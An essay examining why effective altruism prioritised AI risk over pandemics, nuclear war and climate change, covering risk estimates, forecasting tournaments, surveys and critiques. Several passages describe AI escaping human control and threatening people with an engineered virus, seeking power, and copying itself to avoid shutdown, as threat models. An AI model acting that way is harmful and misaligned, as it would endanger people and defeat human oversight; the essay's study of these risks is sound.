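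Recovery isn't guaranteed, as Lewis also says. One catastrophe could cause another, and the societies that emerged from a collapse might be worse than ours at handling the next dangerous technology. But the larger problem with using this argument here is that Ord's estimates already account for it. His 1 in 10 and 1 in 30 are the chances of existential catastrophe, from which humanity by definition doesn't recover. The lack of survivors is a reason to think AI's p is higher than that of pandemics, so multiplying by it again would count it twice.

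Advanced AI could also lock in one set of values without killing anyone, an idea MacAskill develops in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Human rulers die and their successors change course, but an AI system could copy itself indefinitely and keep pursuing the same goals. A government that controlled such systems might entrench its ideology for as long as civilisation lasted. Bostrom's definition of existential risk would cover this outcome if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential, and pandemics have no obvious equivalent. This is a good reason to assign a higher probability to existential catastrophe from AI, though Ord's estimate for unaligned AI may not include cases where the systems obey a tyrant. Reducing this risk also requires different work, since making AI systems more obedient wouldn't help if the danger came from the people they obeyed.

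The most ambitious claim is that safe advanced AI would reduce the other risks. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it would be better for machine superintelligence to come before certain other dangerous technologies, because superintelligence could help humanity manage them and they could do little to make superintelligence safe. Ord's estimates limit how much this could add. He puts the total risk this century at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which leaves 1 in 15 for everything else. Even if making AI safe removed every other risk, AI's p would grow by two-thirds, from 10 percent to about 17 percent. That increase would have been trivial beside AI's 2016 lead over pandemics, but it would matter more now, when the lead may be only 1.7 times.

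Reducing AI risk can reduce pandemic risk, and the reverse is also true. 80,000 Hours fears that AI models could help people make dangerous pathogens, citing tests in which models outperformed most expert virologists on complex laboratory protocols. It also suggests that an AI system that had escaped human control could threaten humanity with an engineered virus, which would take fewer resources than launching a nuclear missile. In that case, detecting outbreaks and protecting people from infection would also reduce AI risk.

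### The case for pandemics

80,000 Hours guesses that catastrophic pandemics are "somewhat less pressing" than AI, but probably not massively less so. It gives two reasons, which follow the formula. Its staff think AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and more people already work on biosecurity. Lewis also considered biosecurity the lesser priority, though not by much.

The table treated the risks as equally tractable. The strongest reply is that people know how to make progress on pandemics, while AI safety researchers still disagree about what their problem is and which methods could solve it. 80,000 Hours describes reusable respirators that cost less than $50, typically filter out 99 percent of particles and can last more than ten years in storage. They would work against a pathogen nobody had seen before, because it would still have to get into people's bodies. Genetic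 sequencing of waste water could reveal a virus before anyone had symptoms, and companies that sell DNA could check what customers are ordering.

Given Lewis's spending figure, pandemic prevention would have to be only 1.7 times as tractable as AI safety to overtake it in 2026. That is a small difference on 80,000 Hours' solvability scale, which ranges from problems where doubling the effort would solve 0.01 percent of the problem to those where it would solve all of it. In 2016, prevention would have had to be 460 times as tractable. The scale allows for a difference that large, but showing it would take much stronger evidence.

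An extra donation doesn't necessarily achieve much, even in a field with proven methods. Maintaining a stockpile of respirators for essential workers around the world for twenty years would cost about $50 billion, according to modelling that 80,000 Hours cites. Few donors could pay for that, so most would end up trying to persuade governments to do it. GiveWell similarly expected a new philanthropist in biosecurity to concentrate on advocacy. The chance of persuading a health ministry is hard to estimate, even if the respirators are proven to work.

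Small gaps in the existing effort may be easier to fill. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning germ weapons, had about three full-time staff when Lewis wrote, and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. Its 2018 meeting ended a day early for lack of money. A field's total spending can hide such gaps, because important work can be neglected even in a field that receives billions of dollars.

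### Nuclear war and climate change

EA analysts usually rank nuclear war lower because they expect some people to survive it. Ord thought that people in places such as New Zealand would probably survive even if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests across much of the world. Governments also have strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war, so outsiders have assumed that a small philanthropic movement can add less.

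Ord's 1 in 1,000 covers only the direct effects of nuclear war. He thought that about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. War between them therefore accounts for more than one percentage point of risk, over ten times his direct estimate for nuclear war, mainly because a world at war would handle other dangers badly. 80,000 Hours thinks that the risk of a deliberately released pathogen may be especially high during such a conflict. With p at 1 percent, preventing war would match AI in 2026 if the world spent $180 million a year on it. It is unclear what counts as such spending, since every foreign ministry would claim that its work helps prevent war.

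Climate change does worst in the comparison because so many people are already working on it. If the problem is defined broadly enough to count all $200 billion of spending, an extra dollar spent on it would be worth less than one spent on AI in 2026, even if climate change were certain to cause an existential catastrophe. This assumes that the two problems are equally tractable.

The best-known objection to treating climate change as a minor existential risk is *Climate Endgame* (2022), in which Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had dangerously neglected the worst outcomes, including worldwide societal collapse and human extinction. They also argued that high levels of warming had received less study than their likelihood warranted. They worried that warming could do harm indirectly, by contributing to wars, causing food and water shortages that set off failures in many countries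 at once, or leaving humanity unable to recover from a separate disaster such as a nuclear war. An estimate of deaths from heat alone would leave out most of these effects.

Kemp's group showed that the research needed to justify a number as low as Ord's had barely begun. This does not prove that his number was too low, but it weakens the case for using it to rank causes. It also suggests considering research on extreme warming separately from the rest of climate policy, which is reasonable if AI safety can be separated from the rest of computing. Research on extreme warming has far less money than wind farms or electric cars, so it might do well on neglectedness even with a small p. At a p of 1 in 1,000, it would match AI if its yearly budget were $18 million and it were equally good at reducing the risk.

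### Did the criteria come before the choice?

The movement's criteria can pick out AI, and in 2016 they did so by a wide margin. This doesn't show whether anyone chose AI because of the criteria.

80,000 Hours credits what is now Coefficient Giving with creating the framework, which 80,000 Hours staff then developed with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI and the institute had already been working on AI for years, and together they did almost all the AI safety work in 2014. People who already took the risk seriously therefore helped design the method 80,000 Hours used to compare it with other problems. This makes the method weaker evidence that the focus on AI was reached independently, though their involvement was not improper, since they were among the few who had thought about how to compare such problems.

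80,000 Hours did make some comparison between AI and other causes, and it published the scores for its ranking in 2016. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI scored as more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, the lowest-rated of ten areas, and readers could take a quiz to see how the ranking changed with other assumptions. The version of the formula given above came slightly later. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that solvability was a qualitative score until early 2017, when it became the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve.

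The staff also didn't rely on the arithmetic alone. They say the exchange rates in their scoring table, such as how much extinction risk is as bad as a given loss of healthy life, are their own considered judgement calls, based on reasoning that is hard to make explicit. They don't believe that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, even when the scores imply it, and they check the results against common sense and other evidence. This is sensible, but it also means that someone who already thought AI was the most important problem could have arrived at the same scores in good faith.

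A better test is how people responded when the inputs changed. Spending on AI safety grew 270-fold in ten years, which should have moved some effort elsewhere unless the estimated risk from AI or its tractability had also risen. A higher risk estimate can't fully offset that growth, because an estimate that starts at 1 in 10 can rise at most tenfold. Tractability may well have improved, since researchers can now run experiments on powerful AI systems that didn't exist in 2016. AI also started so far ahead that it could lose most of its lead and still be the best use of additional money.

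But 80,000 Hours kept AI first, and in 2025 it narrowed its work to AI, after the field had become much less neglected. One reason it gave was that fairly little work had gone into reducing the risks. That was still true in absolute terms, but by the organisation's own formula, neglectedness was a much weaker reason to choose AI than it had been nine years earlier. The decision therefore had to depend more on its staff's belief that AGI might arrive by 2030.

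## How well supported are the probabilities?

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 existential risk from AI is one philosopher's considered judgement, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against. The case for focusing on AI depends on that estimate much more now than it did in 2016, when AI safety had very little funding. One way to check the estimate is to ask people who know about AI or have a good forecasting record, preferably from outside effective altruism.

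### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in discussion with a team.

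The organisers needed a way to reward accuracy about events decades away, including human extinction, after which no prize could be paid. For questions running past 2030, they used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who best predicted the others' forecasts scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

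Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe meant more than 10 percent of humanity dying within five years. An EA Forum post by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median forecasts alongside Ord's estimates.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
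| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |

The AI experts' median estimates for AI were 12 percent for catastrophe and 3 percent for extinction, much higher than the superforecasters'. Experts also gave a higher probability of extinction from nuclear war, at 0.55 percent. Ord's column isn't strictly comparable with the extinction column because it covers existential catastrophe, which is a broader category.

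Persuasion mostly failed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

### The comparison with lower numbers

The superforecasters' figure for AI is 26 times lower than Ord's, but their figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times lower, so AI's lead over pandemics grows under the formula in the previous section. If the two problems are equally tractable and only the most relevant biosecurity spending is counted, an extra dollar in 2016 would have done about 5,800 times as much good on AI as on pandemics by the superforecasters' figures, compared with 460 times by Ord's. In 2026 it would do 21 times as much good, compared with 1.7 times by Ord's.

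On Ord's figures, an extra dollar spent on reducing nuclear risk would do as much good as one spent on AI in 2026 if yearly nuclear spending were $18 million, and the superforecasters' figures raise that level to about $350 million. Governments spend more than this, so AI stays ahead. But the spending figure for AI includes only philanthropic money. If we count only philanthropic money for nuclear war too, and donors gave $35 million a year, an extra dollar would do ten times as much good there as on AI, using the superforecasters' figures.

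The institute also asked participants how they would divide resources among the risks. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. The only exception was the superforecasters' answer, in the later survey, to how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. They gave more to nuclear war than to AI. According to the EA Forum post, they may have thought that AI was underfunded at the time but that nuclear war deserved more money overall.

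So the estimated risk falls sharply, but AI mostly keeps its rank among existential risks. The level still matters to someone choosing between existential risk and global health, though even a 0.38 percent risk amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, not counting future generations.

Ranking AI above pandemics depends on taking both estimates from the same source. Someone who used the superforecasters' estimate for AI and Ord's for pandemics would put pandemics well ahead in 2026. There is some reason not to mix sources, since participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

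### How far to trust the forecasters

The figure for engineered pathogens is the weakest of the three. The funders worried that discussing such pathogens might give people dangerous ideas, so the organisers left the question out of the tournament and asked it once, in the survey afterwards. The probability given for AI is 38 times as high, but that ratio depends on a very small estimate that nobody had debated.

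Small probabilities are also hard to express. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, estimated extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of its staff thought the choice of format affected superforecasters and experts less, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had a view, but the size of the difference is unknown.

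Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave even lower risks. The median for extinction from AI was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters by that measure, and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Skill at predicting others' forecasts may be a sign of good judgement, or it may mean only that superforecasters know one another well, since they were better than the experts at predicting superforecasters' forecasts but not at predicting experts' forecasts.

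The experts may not represent their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. They also dropped out more often, at 51 percent compared with 19 percent. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only some of the participants. He also complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, and that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as the latest round of hype.

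McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. The follow-up survey suggests that this can't explain all of it. When told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, still well below the experts' 6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on questions that can now be checked.

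In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the prominent rationalist blogger Scott Alexander describes trying to take the results seriously. He had put the probability of extinction from AI at 33 percent. He conceded that his usual reasons for disagreeing with experts didn't apply, since the participants understood probability and had no obvious motive to mislead. But he found the arguments McCluskey reported hearing from sceptics poor, and lowered his estimate only to 20–25 percent, at least four times the highest figure he thought the tournament could justify.

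### Eight weeks of disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute asked 22 people with strongly opposed views to find out why they disagreed. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other people in effective altruism. Both groups read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

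The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent at the start of the collaboration to 0.12 percent at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many of the participants who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

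Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding. They also largely agreed that AI would become powerful. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work.

The organisers then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a testing group, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected one of the top cruxes to narrow a 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 percentage points. Progress on most ordinary AI abilities, a common subject of public debate, mattered even less.

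The two sides came closer on longer timescales. Sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace people as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

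The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on such arguments, because the historical record supports the opposite view. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe this one, since it would make them some of the most important people who ever lived.

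In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) favour a psychological explanation for the earlier tournament's results. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This would make sense if they looked for evidence that confirmed their view, and did so more freely when their forecasts couldn't soon be proved wrong. The sceptics could have done the same, and they also barely changed their forecasts.

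### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In 2023 it received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who answered that version.

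The latest survey dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. About 10 percent of the 19,874 researchers invited replied. The analysis excluded people invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 responses. The median had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions of the question, 26 percent of respondents gave at least a 25 percent chance.

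AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good evidence that the 2023 median did not result from worried researchers being more likely to reply, which is a concern with response rates this low. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else.

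The researchers surveyed aren't necessarily good forecasters. Someone who has hardly thought about a question may say 5 percent to mean "unlikely but possible", and AI Impacts doesn't consider the answers highly reliable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the questions and argues that attention to speculative dangers distracts people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Researchers also seem to think about extinction less than the survey's medians might suggest. When a different survey asked more than 4,000 of them an open question about their main concern, only 3 percent named existential risk.

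The surveys are weaker evidence for choosing between causes. AI researchers have no special knowledge of pandemics or nuclear war, and they weren't asked to compare the risks in these questions. Their answers can support a substantial probability for AI risk without showing that it is higher than the probabilities for other risks.

### Thorstad's criticisms

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has challenged both the probabilities and how people use them. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he questions the idea that AI systems able to improve themselves would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. He argues that new ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For instance, continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in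 the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at its slowest step, such as building chip factories, or run into physical limits.

Defenders reply that an AI system could do the research itself. Suppose each doubling of its ability doubles how much research it does in a year. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find, but if it needs three times as much, progress slows. Thorstad's evidence makes the second case more plausible but doesn't rule out the first.

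Some arguments for AI risk don't need such an explosion anyway. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy multiplies a series of probabilities for the years to 2070:

- a 65 percent chance that people can build AI systems that plan and act capably in the world, at an affordable cost;
- an 80 percent chance that they have strong incentives to do so;
- a 40 percent chance that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do;
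- a 65 percent chance that some of those systems then seek power and do enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars.

Together these come to about 14 percent, and further steps brought Carlsmith to about 5 percent for an existential catastrophe. The four figures are judgements that nobody can check, and halving each of them would reduce 14 percent to under 1 percent. In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad objects that Carlsmith offers too little argument for expecting AI systems to seek power at all. A weak argument for a high probability leaves room for very different estimates, though it isn't evidence that the probability is very low.

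*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) is about the value of reducing risk. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives requires humanity to last a billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad points out that if humanity survives one danger, it still faces all the later ones. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep its risk below about 2 in a million per century. He adds that populations may shrink, while Bostrom assumes a billion people throughout.

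A higher estimate of existential risk doesn't make prevention more valuable if the risk is the same every century. If it stayed at Ord's 1 in 6, humanity could expect to survive five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six. The gain is one century whatever the constant rate is.

Ord and others answer that the danger is temporary. If humanity gets through the next century or two, they expect the risk to fall to a very low level and stay there, which would restore most of the value of survival. Thorstad thinks they have given too little reason to expect such a large and lasting fall.

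If he is right, donors have less reason to favor work on existential risk over work on malaria, but they have no new reason to favor work on pandemics over work on AI, because the value of the future affects both equally. His argument could even strengthen the case for work on AI risk if safe superintelligence would permanently reduce the other risks, though that depends on the kind of superintelligence he doubts in his other paper.

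### Garfinkel's question

Criticism also came from inside the movement. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a talk called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* at a 2018 EA conference in London. He accepted that AI could change the world, but argued that to make it a top priority, people needed to show that work done now could make a lasting difference. Someone in the eighteenth century who foresaw the industrial revolution might still have had no useful way to influence its long-term effects.

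He was also uneasy about how little scrutiny the arguments had received. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, the best known, predated most of the recent progress in machine learning and used concepts that were hard to apply to real systems. Newer arguments often existed only in short or informal pieces. Few people had looked for flaws in either the older or the newer arguments, although many were planning careers around them.

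The usual reply is that examining an uncertain danger is part of working on it, and that people can't wait for a finished argument when there may be little time to act. Carlsmith's report also supplied some of the detail that Garfinkel wanted. But it came five years after 80,000 Hours put AI first, so it can't have been a reason for that decision.

### Confidence inside and outside the movement

People close to AI safety tend to give much higher figures than people further from the field. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer before the talks was between 40 and 60 percent.

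| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
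| Audience at the Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% |

The table can't show that contact with the movement raises anyone's estimate, because the questions differ and people chose to attend the Harvard event. People who were already frightened may have sought out the work.

The case for choosing AI over other existential risks didn't depend on the high estimates, though. Superforecasters with few ties to effective altruism ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction and wanted the next dollar spent on it, even though they put the probability well under 1 percent. They weren't entirely independent, since by 2022 much of the writing on AI risk came from people in or near the movement. But the median AI researcher in 2016 also gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. An impartial person could have reached 80,000 Hours' ranking that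 year by combining fairly ordinary beliefs about AI with the fact that very little money was then going into making it safe.

Argument alone could therefore explain the ranking. It explains less well why some people are confident that the risk is 20 percent or more, because well-informed sceptics spent weeks with the same arguments and stayed below 1 percent. That confidence affects how much people will give up to reduce the risk from AI, including work on poverty, and most of the concerned group's confidence predated the study.

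## Was AI a priority before the movement had a name?

Concern about superintelligent AI is about a decade older than effective altruism, and several of the movement's founders knew the people who first raised it. According to the lineage explanation, EA inherited its focus on AI from them, so the comparison of causes that 80,000 Hours published in 2016 only confirmed an earlier choice. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, made the fullest case for this explanation in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023).

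For the explanation to work, the people EA learned from must already have ranked AI above pandemics and nuclear war.

### From hastening superintelligence to fearing it

In the 1990s, people who hoped that technology would free them from ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence talked on the Extropians mailing list. The list was named after extropianism, the belief that we should settle space and create or become many new kinds of mind. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote there. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association as a more academic forum for such ideas.

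Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He was about twenty when he helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build it. He assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also see more clearly what was right, and would act on it. Over the next few years he decided that this assumption was wrong. A machine can be very good at reaching its goals whatever they are, so one with badly chosen goals might kill everyone while pursuing them. The institute turned to the problem of making AI "friendly", though for years Yudkowsky still hoped that the institute would build the first superintelligence itself.

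Bostrom's *Existential Risks* came out in 2002 in a journal originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. It grouped nanotechnology with machine intelligence as technologies that brought unprecedented opportunities and dangers.

Gleiberman argues that transhumanists strategically surrounded their advocacy of AI and biotechnology with concern about safety, and so won respect for ideas that most people associated with science fiction. Some of them certainly wanted respect. But her reading fits Yudkowsky badly, because his new fears led him to give up the plan he had started an institute to carry out.

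By 2002, five years before GiveWell was founded, transhumanists were also making arguments similar to those effective altruists would later make. Gleiberman documents that the Singularity Institute and others were by then using utilitarian calculations to argue that transhumanist projects would save or improve more lives per dollar than other giving.

Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, with support from the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky's posts there became the core reading of LessWrong, which opened in 2009, and many readers moved with him. *2011 Survey Results* reports that 302 of the 1,090 people who answered that year's LessWrong survey had been following since the Overcoming Bias days.

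Few of these readers seem likely to have joined a campaign against poverty. In LessWrong's first user survey, whose *results* appeared in 2009, 42 of the 146 people with an opinion on aid to Africa thought it was almost always bad, and only 24 thought it was almost always good. The rest thought it could do good in a few cases.

A smaller forum, Felicifia, brought some of them together with people who cared a great deal about poverty. Its members were mostly utilitarians, who judge actions by how much wellbeing they produce, and they argued there about poor people, farmed animals and human extinction. Ord announced an early version of Giving What We Can on Felicifia in 2007. MacAskill posted there too, and the name "80,000 Hours" came from a discussion on the forum in 2011. That September, Jesper Östman asked members for help with a questionnaire that would test views on extinction threats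 among about 400 members of the public (*Existential risk survey study*, 2011).

### The ties between EA's founders and Bostrom's circle

Gleiberman spent four years observing EA's online community without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 public texts, including forum posts, tax forms and since-deleted web pages, and analysed 4,836 of them. About a quarter came from the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia. Most of the others came from the sites of more than 233 organisations and the blogs of about 90 leading members. She interviewed nobody, because she expected members to be less candid with a researcher than with one another.

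The ties she found are close:

- Ord met Bostrom at Oxford in 2003, and he writes in *The Precipice* that he thinks Bostrom introduced him to existential risk that same day. They were working together by 2004. Ord was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute when he thought of Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped to make its first logo.
- Beckstead helped to found the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 and the Centre for Effective Altruism soon after. In between, he won a Future of Humanity Institute essay contest with part of his thesis on existential risk.
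- Pablo Stafforini, later MacAskill's research assistant, founded the Argentine chapter of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003.
- Carl Shulman, one of the thinkers with most influence in EA, posted an agenda on Felicifia in 2007 that Gleiberman calls virtually identical to the movement's longtermist agenda today.

Gleiberman is right that several of EA's founders took existential risk seriously before the movement existed, but she offers less evidence about AI in particular. She usually writes "AI-safety/x-risk" as if it were one cause, and much of what she cites under that heading concerns extinction in general. Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with showing him how to compare charities by their health effects, was arguing by 2006 that reducing existential risk was the cheapest way to save lives. But when Matheny published a worked calculation the following year, he used asteroid defence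 as his example.

Ord's history also counts against the idea that effective altruism simply inherited Bostrom's priorities. Ord had known Bostrom and his arguments for four years when he proposed an organisation whose members would give a tenth of their income to fight poverty.

The other half of early EA had none of these ties. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld came to GiveWell from finance, and Karnofsky publicly rejected the Singularity Institute's case in 2012, though he later came to support it. The movement's largest funder grew out of GiveWell, so such ties can explain why that funder turned to AI only if someone from Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's circle first changed Karnofsky's mind.

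### Poverty for the public, AI for the core?

Gleiberman's main claim is that EA has had two messages from the start. The general public heard about mosquito nets and children dying of preventable diseases, while committed members talked about existential risk. Vague, attractive phrases such as "doing good" made it possible to address both audiences with the same sentence. Impartiality meant to the public that a child abroad mattered as much as a child next door, but to committed members it mainly meant that people born in the distant future mattered as much as anyone alive now.

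A recruitment "funnel" then moved people from the first message to the second. The Centre for Effective Altruism used this word in 2018 for a series of stages it wanted to help people move through, from "audience" through "followers", "participants" and "contributors" to "core". In Gleiberman's account, poverty drew people in, and AI occupied those who reached the core. She thinks that when journalists noticed EA's apparent turn to the long-term future in 2022, leaders were saying in public what they had long said to one another.

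Some of her sources support this strongly. In 2011, a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can told a high-school student on Felicifia that the group that became 80,000 Hours was right to "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let committed members hear about existential risk. The leader added that resources could go to existential risk later if an excellent opportunity came up. Two years later, Yudkowsky wrote that the other parts of EA mattered only because they raised its visibility and brought people to "the actual plot". Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, advised people like himself in 2015 to be "kind of quiet about it" in material for the public. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run a fundraising group called Raising for Effective Giving, said in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

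The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductions to EA full of examples about global poverty. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to find that the core cared most about the far future, but uneasy that the public material was so different. He compared the arrangement with "a conspiracy or a church". Sam Hilton, who organised local groups, met people who suspected that EA's offer to help them do good was meant to lead them to an answer chosen in advance.

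Other sources fit poorly with the claim of concealment, and Gleiberman herself describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new effective altruists usually start with poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". Gleiberman quotes this as evidence of the movement's real aim, but it is also a public description of people changing their minds. In May 2012, the 80,000 Hours website had a page presenting the Future of Humanity Institute as a cause, which Gleiberman includes in her references. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work on poverty had inspired Giving What We Can, ended his popular 2015 book about EA with a chapter that covered Bostrom's arguments and MIRI's work.

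The advice to keep quiet also shows that the people who prioritised AI risk didn't control what the movement said. Alexander was answering people who wanted EA to distance itself from AI risk, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in 2016 against hiding it. By 2019, a guide for local organisers recommended opening with poverty or animals and then mentioning AI, so that newcomers wouldn't feel misled. This was probably both more honest and better public relations.

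Most of the movement's recorded grants up to 2022 went to global health, which is a lot to spend on poverty if it was bait. Some of that money came from donors who had no interest in AI. But Open Philanthropy was also giving GiveWell's charities hundreds of millions of dollars when its leaders already took AI risk seriously, and they could have bought a good reputation for far less.

Gleiberman's categories also make her conclusion partly true by definition. She calls people who joined through the public message and still put poverty first "grassroots effective altruists", and places them between the movement's inside and outside. She grants that some deeply involved members prioritise poverty. But if the core consists mainly of people who hold the core's views, we learn little from its agreement about AI. Even the highly engaged members in the 2024 survey would have given well under half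 of EA's resources to longtermist causes.

She has "no doubt" that everyone working in EA sincerely believes they are doing good. That rules out the crudest version of the charge, that leaders praised mosquito nets without caring about malaria. The remaining charge is that some leaders promoted their most appealing cause first and hoped recruits would later move to the one the leaders thought more important. Political parties and churches often do this too, but a newcomer who gave money or chose a career because of the public message still had a fair complaint if his recruiters already thought he should do something else.

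Even if the funnel was deliberate, that wouldn't explain why people moved through it. One member, who came for GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept the case for existential risk and never felt "duped". We would expect to hear this from someone persuaded by a good argument, but also from someone who gradually adopted the opinions of new friends. Gleiberman quotes documents rather than counting them, and she spoke to none of the people who wrote them, so we can't tell from her study how common either experience was.

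### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a broader version of the lineage explanation in 2024. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism;
- singularitarianism, the belief that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
- cosmism, which is close to extropianism;
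- rationalism, in the sense of Yudkowsky's community;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

In their view, these form one bundle of ideas, which drives both the race to build AI and much of the fear of it. Torres, a former longtermist, considers these ideas profoundly dangerous and argues that a movement that expects paradise may accept almost any harm to people alive now to reach it.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label captures something. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to determine it. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delay will kill people. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice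 at once how much the two parties agree on, since both think that citizens should vote and may criticise their rulers.

Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven as accepting them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or fill the galaxy with digital minds. Brennan also thinks the dispute over priorities is mostly about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they believe AI might kill everyone within thirty years, whatever they think about future generations.

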